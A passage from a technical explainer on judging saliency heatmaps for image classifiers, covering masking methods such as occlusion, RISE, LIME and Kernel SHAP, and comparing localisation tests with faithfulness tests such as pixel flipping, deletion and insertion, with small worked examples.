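| Set negative values to zero, divide by the largest | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
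| Stretch so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Keep signs, divide by the largest absolute value | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |

Pixel 3 is as bright as pixel 2 in one version and completely dark in two others. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for everyday photographs. Their explanation is that a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, so the sign of the gradient has little to do with whether the pixel matters. For white digits on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping. In SmoothGrad, the result also depends on whether the software averages before or after taking absolute values. Values of +5 and -5 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 5, so the noise stays.

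Colour images have three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the software must merge them. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Samek and colleagues also tried the square root of the sum of squares, and for LRP they added the channels. For a pixel with the values 3, -3 and 0, these three methods give 3, about 4.2 and 0. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so their published pictures are smoother than maps from a single backward pass.

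A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, nearly everything else turns black. To deal with these outliers, Smilkov and colleagues clip every value above the 99th percentile to that percentile. Each map is also rescaled so that some pixel always gets the brightest colour, even if the largest score is tiny, so you can't tell from two heatmaps which classifier responded more strongly.

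Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge coarse maps with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages. When the 2 by 2 Grad-CAM map with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere is enlarged, its centre gets a value of 0.25, although the network computed nothing for that spot. The soft round glow typical of Grad-CAM comes largely from this step, so its outline shouldn't be mistaken for the outline of a defect.

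Some displays combine the map with the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying a map by the image can introduce edges that were never in the map, and Bach and colleagues drew prominent edges from the photograph over some of their published heatmaps. Such overlays help readers match the map to parts of the photograph, but they also make the map look more closely fitted to the object than it is.

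Heatmap colours have no fixed meaning. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) uses the popular "jet" scale, with red for the highest relevance and blue for the lowest. In the tissue study, blue marks evidence against the class, and pixels that don't matter fall in the middle of the scale. One figure by Selvaraju and colleagues marks evidence for the class in red in some panels and in blue in others.

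## Explaining with masks and surrogate models

Masking methods hide parts of an image, run the classifier on what remains and record how the output changes. They work even when an engineer can run the classifier but can't look inside it to get gradients or feature maps, for example because a supplier delivers it as a sealed program.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a classifier had found the object or was relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and monitored the classifier's output. The heatmap shows how far the output fell at each position.

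In the three-pixel network from the previous section, we can hide one pixel at a time by replacing it with a fill value, here black (zero). Hiding pixel 1 lowers the score for class A from 4 to 0, hiding pixel 2 lowers it to 3, and hiding pixel 3 raises it to 5. The drops in score give the map $(4,1,-1)$, the same as gradient times input.

Occlusion can miss evidence that an image contains twice. Suppose a part has two scratches and either is enough for the classifier to answer "scratched". Hiding either one leaves the other in view, so the output stays the same and both scratches appear dark in the heatmap.

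### RISE

Hiding several regions at once gets around this problem. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, and shift it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask turns the hidden regions dark. They repeat this with $N$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$ and average the masks, using the class probability $f$ as the weight:

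$$R_j\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M_j]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_{i,j}$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $M_{i,j}$ is the value of mask $i$ at pixel $j$. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that if we ignore the soft edges, the result is the mean probability over all masks that keep pixel $j$.

An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the average output rather than zero. If we use the class score instead of the probability in the three-pixel network, the average over all eight masks is 2 and the RISE map is $(4, 2.5, 1.5)$. Pixel 3 has a positive value even though it lowers the score. Subtracting the average gives $(2, 0.5, -0.5)$, which is half the occlusion map.

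Petsiuk and colleagues chose a coarse grid because masking each pixel separately can make the output erratic and would require far more samples. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels, so RISE maps are smooth and can't trace a fine crack. The maps also contain sampling noise, which was visible in the background of some maps even with 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

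### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses the masked images to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier around one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any kind of classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure for images:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position, and produced about 60 superpixels per photograph in their tests.
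2. Toss a coin for each superpixel to decide whether to hide it. The default fill value is the superpixel's own mean colour. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Run the classifier on every masked image and record the class probability.
4. Give each masked image a weight for its closeness to the original. If a share $t$ of the superpixels is hidden, the weight is $\exp\!\big(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2/2\nu^2\big)$. The kernel width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default, so the weight is 0.98 with a tenth of the superpixels hidden, 0.50 with half and 0.02 with nine tenths.
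5. Fit a linear model $g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jz_j$ to the recorded probabilities, with $z_j=1$ if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
6. Colour the superpixels by their coefficients $\beta_j$, usually only the five largest positive ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues kept the linear model sparse. They first picked a few superpixels with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted coefficients for only those superpixels. By default, the software now uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients a little but keeps them all, so superpixels are selected only when the explanation is displayed.

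The surrogate is exact on the three-pixel network when the fill is black and each pixel is its own segment. No hidden unit receives a negative input under any mask, so the score for class A is always $4z_1+z_2-z_3$. Least squares therefore recovers the coefficients $(4,1,-1)$ and an intercept of 0, however the masks are weighted.

A real classifier is rarely this additive. Take one that outputs 1 only when two segments are both visible, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the best linear fit is $-0.25+0.5z_1+0.5z_2$:

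| Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | -0.25 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0 | 0.25 |
| Visible | Visible | 1 | 0.75 |

The surrogate is off by 0.25 every time, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared differences between the classifier's outputs and their mean add up to 0.75. The fit therefore explains two thirds of the variance.

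Garreau and Mardaoui extended this kind of analysis to a classifier that responds only if an entire shape is visible. When the kernel is wide and the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each superpixel gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficient is about 1 if the shape fits inside one superpixel and about 0.06 if it extends over five. Each additional superpixel halves the coefficient, even if it contains only a tiny corner of the shape. A long crack could therefore look much weaker than a small spot, even if the classifier depends completely on both.

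They also proved that, with a wide kernel, the coefficient of a superpixel approaches

$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f]\big)$$

The first term is what RISE estimates. If RISE used the same superpixels and fill value, the two methods would rank the superpixels identically.

Garreau and Mardaoui argue that, for smooth classifiers, a LIME coefficient should be close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients values inside the superpixel, with the filled-in image as the baseline. They measured the overlap between each method's top five superpixels as the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but only 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large photograph classifier. Random choice would give about 0.05 for InceptionV3. They didn't test which method was more faithful when the two disagreed.

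### Kernel SHAP

LIME's intercept and coefficients don't have to add up to the classifier's output. In the two-segment example, they add up to 0.75, but the output for the full image is 1. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) requires the sum to be exact. It also requires that missing inputs get a value of zero, and that a segment's value never fall when the model changes so that the segment contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

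Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For an image, the method reveals the segments one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each segment causes. In the two-segment example, the output rises to 1 with whichever segment is revealed second. Each segment comes second in half the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5.

Kernel SHAP obtains these values from the same kind of regression as LIME, with different weights. A mask that leaves $k$ of $M$ segments visible gets the weight

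$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

Kernel SHAP's weight is infinite for $k=0$ and $k=M$, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on the fully hidden and fully visible images. With ten segments, a mask that shows one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that shows five has a weight of 0.0014. Kernel SHAP therefore gives the most weight to nearly complete and nearly empty images, whereas LIME gives an image less weight as more of it is hidden. If a classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 only when five particular segments are all visible, Kernel SHAP attributes 0.2 to each of them.

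The solution is unique only once the user has defined "hidden". Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling the hidden region without regard to the rest of the image and filling it with what the visible part makes likely. The two approaches give different Shapley values unless the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels rarely are. The exact calculation requires evaluating every mask, about $10^{18}$ for 60 segments, so in practice Kernel SHAP has to sample too.

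### What a good fit certifies

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear near the image. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the masked images and showing it to the user. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of variance the surrogate explains. A high $R^2$ means adding up separate segment effects closely reproduces the classifier's outputs on images masked in this particular way.

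Two classifiers with different logic can have the same coefficients and the same $R^2$. If either segment is enough on its own, the best equally weighted fit is $0.25+0.5z_1+0.5z_2$, which again explains two thirds of the variance. The fits differ only in the intercept, which a heatmap doesn't show.

| Method | Both segments needed | Either segment enough |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
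| RISE | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Kernel SHAP | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, for a significant number of images, a classifier can reach a confident prediction in several different ways. A single list of coefficients can't show which segments work together and which can replace each other.

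The fit also does not reveal cues that no segment can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Hiding some patches leaves the tint in the rest, so the model's output might never change. The surrogate would then fit perfectly with every coefficient at zero.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a classifier of scanned documents, using nine ways of dividing the page into segments. They measured how well the surrogate model fit with each one. They also blacked out the segments in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the area under the probability curve, which should be small if the ranking is right. The best fit, an $R^2$ of 0.57, came from using each block of text as a segment and the rest of the page as one more. This version also had the largest area,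 0.36, so its ranking was the worst of the nine by that test.

A low $R^2$ doesn't make the coefficients meaningless either. In the two-segment example, the coefficient of 0.5 is the average effect of revealing a segment, but it doesn't show that the effect depends entirely on whether the other segment is visible.

### Variation between runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same image can differ. Telnoff and colleagues measured the rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. It averaged 0.43 with quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC (another superpixel algorithm), and 0.93 with blocks of text as the segments. The runs agreed less with more segments, which require estimating more coefficients from the same number of samples.

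LIME's rankings agreed better from run to run in a test on photographs. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs with the default settings. Their agreement score of 0.889 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88. However, they compared only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, while Telnoff and colleagues ranked every segment. Superpixels with almost no effect are bound to change rank between runs, and few users would care. So the ranking of LIME's top superpixels may be fairly repeatable even when its full ranking isn't.

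Both studies kept the segments fixed between runs. In the stability experiments in *GLIME* (2023), this required fixing quickshift's random seed, so in ordinary use the segments themselves may add some variation.

More samples help, but as *S-LIME* (2021) points out, it's hard to know in advance how many are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. The number their theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6\times10^{27}$ at the default width. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 will be.

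### Segments, kernel width and fill value

The choice of segments can hide a shortcut. Many of the documents in Telnoff and colleagues' collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers lose much accuracy when the codes are obscured. With each block of text as a segment, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC segments, it ranked the code among the top five in only five of those 15, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding background. The comparison somewhat favors text blocks because the 15 documents were chosen using the text-block maps, but an engineer who saw only the SLIC maps would probably have missed the codes.

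LIME mostly describes how the classifier treats images that are half missing, even though the kernel width is supposed to make the surrogate local. With 60 superpixels, a random mask hides about 30, and fewer than one in a million hides under ten. A narrower kernel shifts the weight to the images with the fewest hidden superpixels, but there are so few of them that the coefficients become less stable.

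The width can also change the coefficients. If an image has only two segments, the default width gives a weight of 1 to the full image, 0.50 to each image with one segment hidden and almost 0 to the empty one. As with occlusion, both coefficients are then close to 1 when the classifier needs both segments, and close to 0 when either is enough. The measure of distance between images also affects the weights, and *LIMEtree* (2020) uses a measure chosen because it gave more intelligible explanations.

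The fill value matters because a segment that resembles its replacement hardly changes when LIME hides it. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for a linear model, you can compute a segment's coefficient by multiplying each pixel's weight in the model by the difference between the pixel and the fill, then adding the results. In the three-pixel network, changing the fill from 0 to 1 changes the map from $(4,1,-1)$ to $(2,0,0)$. The default fill is the segment's own mean colour, so an evenly coloured segment always gets about zero, however much the classifier relies on it.

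A fill can also look like a defect. In *LIME*, a master's thesis on textile inspection, Pereira (2024) used LIME on a network that finds and labels fabric defects. Across 2,000 images with black fill, 146 colour stains were visible, but the network reported 9,136 because it mistook the black patches for stains. With the best of the nine fills, a pattern, the network still reported 232 colour stains where 108 were visible. Tests that score heatmaps by hiding pixels have the same problem.

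Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a band-aid, and none of them made the band-aid the most important superpixel. LIME did find it when an inpainting network filled the gap with a plausible background. But inpainting can also restore the masked object. In a picture of three rose hips, the network redrew the fruit from traces left at the edge of the mask, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by eight pixels solved this.

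### Cost in queries

Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion with a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, this takes 441 queries if the square stays inside the frame. LIME takes 1,000 by default, and RISE takes several thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one image in 2016, and Pereira needed about six with the textile network. On a modern graphics processor, Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds with the default fill and about 12 with inpainting. Those last two times are short enough for investigating a rejected part, but too long for explaining every part on a fast production line.

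### Why LIME maps look tidy

Superpixels follow the edges in a photograph because they group pixels of similar colour. A LIME map therefore consists of patches with crisp outlines that tend to fit the objects, whatever the classifier does. The classifier determines only one number per patch. If an engineer replaced the classifier with a random number generator, LIME would still highlight five crisp patches. If the object took up 20 of 60 superpixels, five patches chosen at random would include at least one on the object 88% of the time.

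A scratch with strong edges may get a superpixel to itself, and if that superpixel's coefficient is high, the map will trace the scratch precisely. Only the coefficient is evidence about the classifier, because the outline would look the same even if the classifier had responded to just one end of the scratch. A plain gradient looks more scattered partly because it has a separate value for every pixel and nothing to group them.

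*LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline the segments themselves, for instance by drawing around a skin lesion. This avoids a problem its developers had seen in LIME, where superpixels can cut across objects or change with image noise. A user can then test whether hiding the whole lesion changes the output. But if the heatmap highlights the lesion, the highlighted area fits it closely because the user drew the outline.

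## The case for choosing heatmaps that look right

The papers that introduced guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad support their methods mainly with pictures. Springenberg and colleagues had trained a network without pooling layers and wanted to see what its upper layers responded to. Guided backpropagation produced recognisable shapes there, while an older method, the deconvolutional network, did not. In case the lack of pooling had put the older method at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They concluded that their method "produces sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions" than earlier ones, but they did not measure sharpness.

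Smilkov and colleagues judged saliency maps by eye because they had no ground truth to score them against. Like five earlier papers, they looked for two qualities. One was visual coherence, meaning that "the highlights are only on the object of interest, not the background". The other was discriminativity, or how well the maps tell objects apart. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. They found SmoothGrad more coherent than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and more discriminative than any method they compared it with.

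We can check whether a method is discriminative by comparing its maps for different classes. Smilkov and colleagues displayed this by scaling the maps for two classes to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracting one from the other. In the three-pixel network, the absolute gradients for classes A and B, each divided by its largest value, are $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The difference is $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$, so the maps tell the classes apart. With guided backpropagation, both maps are $(1,1,0)$ and the difference is zero everywhere. An edge detector would also fail to tell the classes apart, however good its picture looked.

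Saliency methods still get credit for heatmaps that look right. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* commends SmoothGrad's maps as closer to human expectations and easier to interpret. There are also arguments that a good map should look right.

### When only the object predicts the label

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of metal plates into "scratched" and "sound" and is almost always right about new plates. If the two kinds of plate differ only in the scratch, the classifier must be using the scratch, so a correct map should highlight it. An engineer could then reject any method whose maps highlight other areas, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

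This argument works only if nothing else in the images predicts the label, including the lighting, the camera and the production batch. The heatmap must also show evidence that the classifier used, whereas the plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel. A faint dark line on sound metal might raise the score for "scratched", so a gradient map could correctly be bright far from the scratch. Even when both conditions hold, the argument can only rule out methods whose maps miss the scratch. A method that ignores the classifier may still highlight the scratch, which is why researchers also use randomisation tests.

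The assumption that only the object matters often fails for ordinary photographs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. The heatmaps highlighted rails for "train", tableware for "dining table" and mostly water for "boat". They concluded that the informative part of a picture may be its context. The assumption may hold better for inspection photographs, because the part, the camera and the background stay the same, but an engineer would have to confirm that for each dataset.

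Even a classifier that uses the object may use only part of it. On pictures of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool, while a deep network relied largely on the animal's outline. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built this distinction into a set of artificial cell images. Three of their classes are rectangular cells that differ only in border colour, so the correct map marks the border most strongly and the rest of the cell more weakly. The argument therefore supports heat somewhere on the object, but not all over it. It also helps little with plates classified as sound, since there is no scratch to highlight.

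### Whether people can read the map

A heatmap can also fail because the person looking at it can't understand it. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) describe an explanation as a mediator between a model and its user, and say it must be at least minimally faithful and intelligible to be useful. They argue that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, because people make sense of it by relating it to what they already know. In their example, a program labels a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem, and a teacher finds that explanation nonsensical.

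This argument assumes that people can't understand what they don't expect, which seems too strong. A heatmap of scattered dots may well be unreadable, but a bright spot on a source tag is easy to read, even though it is surprising. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. An engineer can act on that evidence only if they understand the explanation. Their argument does support preferring legible maps, with clear regions and little clutter.

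They also don't consider people's preferences a sufficient test. They write that asking participants to pick the best of several explanations comes close to measuring plausibility, but doesn't measure intelligibility or faithfulness.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

The best practical argument for looking at heatmaps is that people have found real faults that way. In the standard example, the horse tag, Bach and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network on the same photo collection. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all the others. But the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while nearly all the heat in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was on the tag.

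One odd heatmap could be an accident, so Bach and colleagues averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of horse pictures, and the corner still stood out. When they removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, while the deep network's heatmap hardly changed. Lapuschkin and colleagues later confirmed the shortcut by pasting the tag onto the picture of the Ferrari.

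Before interpreting any heatmaps, Bach and colleagues replaced image regions with random noise, starting with the hottest, and checked that the classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This gave them some evidence, beyond the maps' appearance, that the maps were faithful.

People can also miss shortcuts when they inspect heatmaps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at heatmaps for all 20 classes in the collection and overlooked a shortcut in their own deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The team noticed this only after a program had grouped the heatmaps by similarity. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. For horses, the same program separated four strategies: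 using the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in portrait pictures, and the tag in landscape pictures.

These discoveries are good reasons to look at heatmaps, but they are findings about the classifier, not the saliency method. They are also evidence against choosing a method by how its heatmaps look. Suppose an engineer had tried several methods on the Fisher vector classifier and kept the one whose heatmaps best fitted the horse. The engineer would have rejected LRP, because its heatmaps highlighted the tag, and would have missed the shortcut.

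### Localisation tests

Judging heatmaps by eye is slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often compare them with regions that people have marked. Dembinsky and colleagues counted 119 publications that evaluate explanations against a dataset with annotated or artificially constructed answers, more than used any other kind of test in their review.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. A heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls on a marked object of the right class. The accuracy for each class is the fraction of heatmaps that score a hit, and the final score is the average over classes.

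Intersection over union (IoU) takes the whole region into account. A threshold turns the heatmap into a set $B$ of bright pixels, which the test compares with the marked region, or mask, $A$. A third measure is the share of the heat that falls inside the mask. For a map with non-negative values $R_j$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap A|}{|B\cup A|}, \qquad \text{share inside}=\frac{\sum_{j\in A}R_j}{\sum_j R_j}$$

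Take two heatmaps of 4 by 4 pixels, where the mask is the four pixels in the middle:

$$H_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&9&5&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&2&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | $H_1$ | $H_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
| IoU, counting pixels above half the maximum | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Share of heat inside the mask | 16/20 = 0.80 | 5/17 = 0.29 |

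The pointing game doesn't distinguish a concentrated map from a nearly uniform one. Tjoa and Guan call it "extremely loose" because the result depends on a single pixel. IoU depends on the threshold for counting a pixel as bright. If every pixel above zero counts, the IoU of $H_1$ rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the image and uses neither the image's content nor the classifier. On one photo collection it scored 69.5%, slightly above LRP's 68.1% with one of the networks. The control does well because people tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other class in view, it scored 42.6%, while the plain gradient scored 59.8%. A localisation score therefore means little without such a control.

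The test also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, to be fair to coarse methods such as CAM. For a crack 3 pixels wide, that margin would make the target 33 pixels wide. Lorentz and colleagues used a distance-based version for their steel sheets. Scoring against boxes would also count heat on sound metal as correct, because a diagonal crack of the same width covers only about 4% of a box of 100 by 100 pixels.

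A method can do well on one localisation test and badly on another. Zhang and colleagues' method passes a signal back through positive connections only. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game, against 79.3% for the ordinary version. But its error in drawing a box around the main object was 57.0%, while the ordinary version's was 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that contrastive maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an object. Whether such a map looks right depends on whether the heat is meant to touch the object or cover it.

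Bach and colleagues used a similar calculation to assess classifiers rather than heatmaps. They divided the average heat outside the object's box by the average heat inside it. If the middle pixels are treated as the box, this ratio is 0.08 for $H_1$ and 0.80 for $H_2$. Bach and colleagues took a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relied on context, and found higher ratios for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network. A localisation test would treat a high ratio as a fault in the heatmap, and the ratio alone doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

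### Saliency-Bench

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, ran localisation tests on a larger scale. The benchmark's eight datasets include pets, everyday objects, lung nodules, pancreatic tumours and X-rays of luggage. They tested six saliency methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They measured alignment, meaning agreement with the marked regions, with the pointing game and mean IoU (the average IoU over all test images). They also ran an insertion test for faithfulness.

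In three of the datasets, the marked region is the outline of the foreground, used in place of a human explanation. In the pet dataset, for example, a heatmap gets the top score for covering the whole animal, even if the classifier needs only the ears to recognise the breed.

With ResNet-18, RISE had the highest mean IoU on five of the eight datasets. Grad-CAM had the lowest on six, including both medical ones, although the paper's text says that it tended to do better on those. On the luggage X-rays, Grad-CAM ranked first in the pointing game (0.698) but last in mean IoU (0.124). A broad patch of heat centred on the forbidden item would produce that combination. The correlation between the two alignment measures on ResNet-18 ranged from 0.09 to 0.85, depending on the method. An engineer who wants a map that looks right therefore still has to decide which measure to trust.

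The benchmark also includes a vision transformer and uses its attention weights as the heatmap. On five datasets, these maps had a higher mean IoU than any of the six methods on ResNet-18. But the classifier changed along with the method, so this result doesn't show that attention is the better saliency method. Attention weights are also the same whichever class an engineer asks about, so they can score well without explaining why the transformer chose one class over another.

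The results for pancreatic tumours are the hardest to interpret. Every method had a mean IoU below 0.13 on both convolutional networks, perhaps because the tumours are small or the methods are poor. The healthy scans also came from one archive and the scans with tumours from another, which Saliency-Bench acknowledges could introduce unintended bias. If the networks learned to recognise the archive, there would be little reason to expect a faithful heatmap to fall on the tumour, so a low score would count in its favour.

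## The case for choosing by faithfulness tests

Localisation tests can penalise a heatmap for correctly showing that the classifier relied on something other than the object. In 2015, Samek and colleagues proposed a different standard, believing that nobody had yet asked how to measure a heatmap's quality objectively. They argued that a heatmap represents the classifier's view, so it doesn't have to match human intuition or cover the object. If a heatmap marks certain pixels as the most important to the classifier's answer, for example, only the classifier's behaviour can show whether they were.

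One of their examples is a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it doesn't explain why the classifier answered 3 and not 8. Part of the evidence is the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes, and the map leaves that space out.

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues made the same argument against localisation tests, using the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. They concluded that keeping people out of the scoring is fairer to the classifier and saves time and money.

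This is a convincing argument against using taste as evidence of faithfulness, but it assumes we know how to interpret a heatmap. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the map alone doesn't settle this. The same numbers could rank the pixels, predict how the score will change, or select pixels that are enough for the answer. The tests below check different interpretations, so they can give conflicting results for the same map.

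### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, flipped the pixels of black-and-white images in order of relevance and watched the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues extended this to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by heat.
2. Replace the hottest region with random noise and record the classifier's output $f$ for the class.
3. Continue with the next region until 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, are gone.
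4. Average the falls in output over all steps, and then over all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ for the number of replacements, its value for one image is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

A high AOPC means that the output fell early, so maps score well when they put the most important regions first. Samek and colleagues chose random noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the output. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

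A random map doesn't score zero, because noise anywhere in a photograph can lower the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues therefore reported each method's AOPC relative to a random order. LRP did best on all three photo collections, and the deconvolutional network came second. The advantage over a random order was smaller for cluttered scenes, which have evidence for the class almost everywhere.

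The plain gradient did worse than a random ordering of regions on one collection of photographs. Samek and colleagues suggest that these photographs differed from the classifier's training images, which made its gradients less reliable. The test also replaces whole regions, whereas the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes. A low AOPC is therefore a good reason not to rank regions by the gradient, but it doesn't show that the gradient mismeasures the classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes.

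### Deletion and insertion

For the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to black, starting with the hottest, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. The area under this curve is the deletion AUC, and lower is better. With $n$ equal steps,

$$\text{deletion AUC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again starting with the hottest. The score uses the same formula, but higher is better.

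The three-pixel network shows how deletion works. Its image is $(2,1,1)$ and its score for class A is 4. We can use the class score in place of the probability:

| Pixels removed | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| First | 0 | 3 |
| First two | -1 | -1 |
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion AUC | 1/3 | 4/3 |

For the order 1, 2, 3, the three steps have average heights of 2, -0.5 and -0.5. These add up to 1, and each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, so the area is 1/3. For the order 2, 1, 3, the heights are 3.5, 1 and -0.5, and the area is 4/3. The order 1, 2, 3 scores better because it removes the pixel with the largest contribution first. A random map would score 2 on average, which is the mean area over all six possible orders.

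The score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. The plain gradient $(2,1,-1)$ and gradient times input $(4,1,-1)$ both rank them 1, 2, 3, so they get the same score. Guided backpropagation's map, $(2,2,0)$, ties pixels 1 and 2, so its area is 1/3 or 4/3, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

Deletion rewards a ranking that quickly removes something the classifier needs, while insertion rewards one that quickly supplies enough for the answer. Suppose an image has four segments, two with a scratch and two with plain background. One classifier outputs 1 only if both scratches are visible, and another outputs 1 if either is visible. A hidden segment shows nothing in either test. The areas are:

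| Ranking | Both needed: deletion | Both needed: insertion | Either enough: deletion | Either enough: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scratches first | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| One scratch first, the other last | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Random order, on average | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second ranking is poor because it puts a scratch below the background. Only insertion detects this mistake when the classifier needs both scratches, and only deletion detects it when either scratch is enough, which is a good reason to run both tests. The last row shows that a random map's score depends on the classifier, so a deletion AUC of 0.3 may be good or bad.

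The shape of a map also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information early. The paper prefers deletion because its first altered images are still close to the original.

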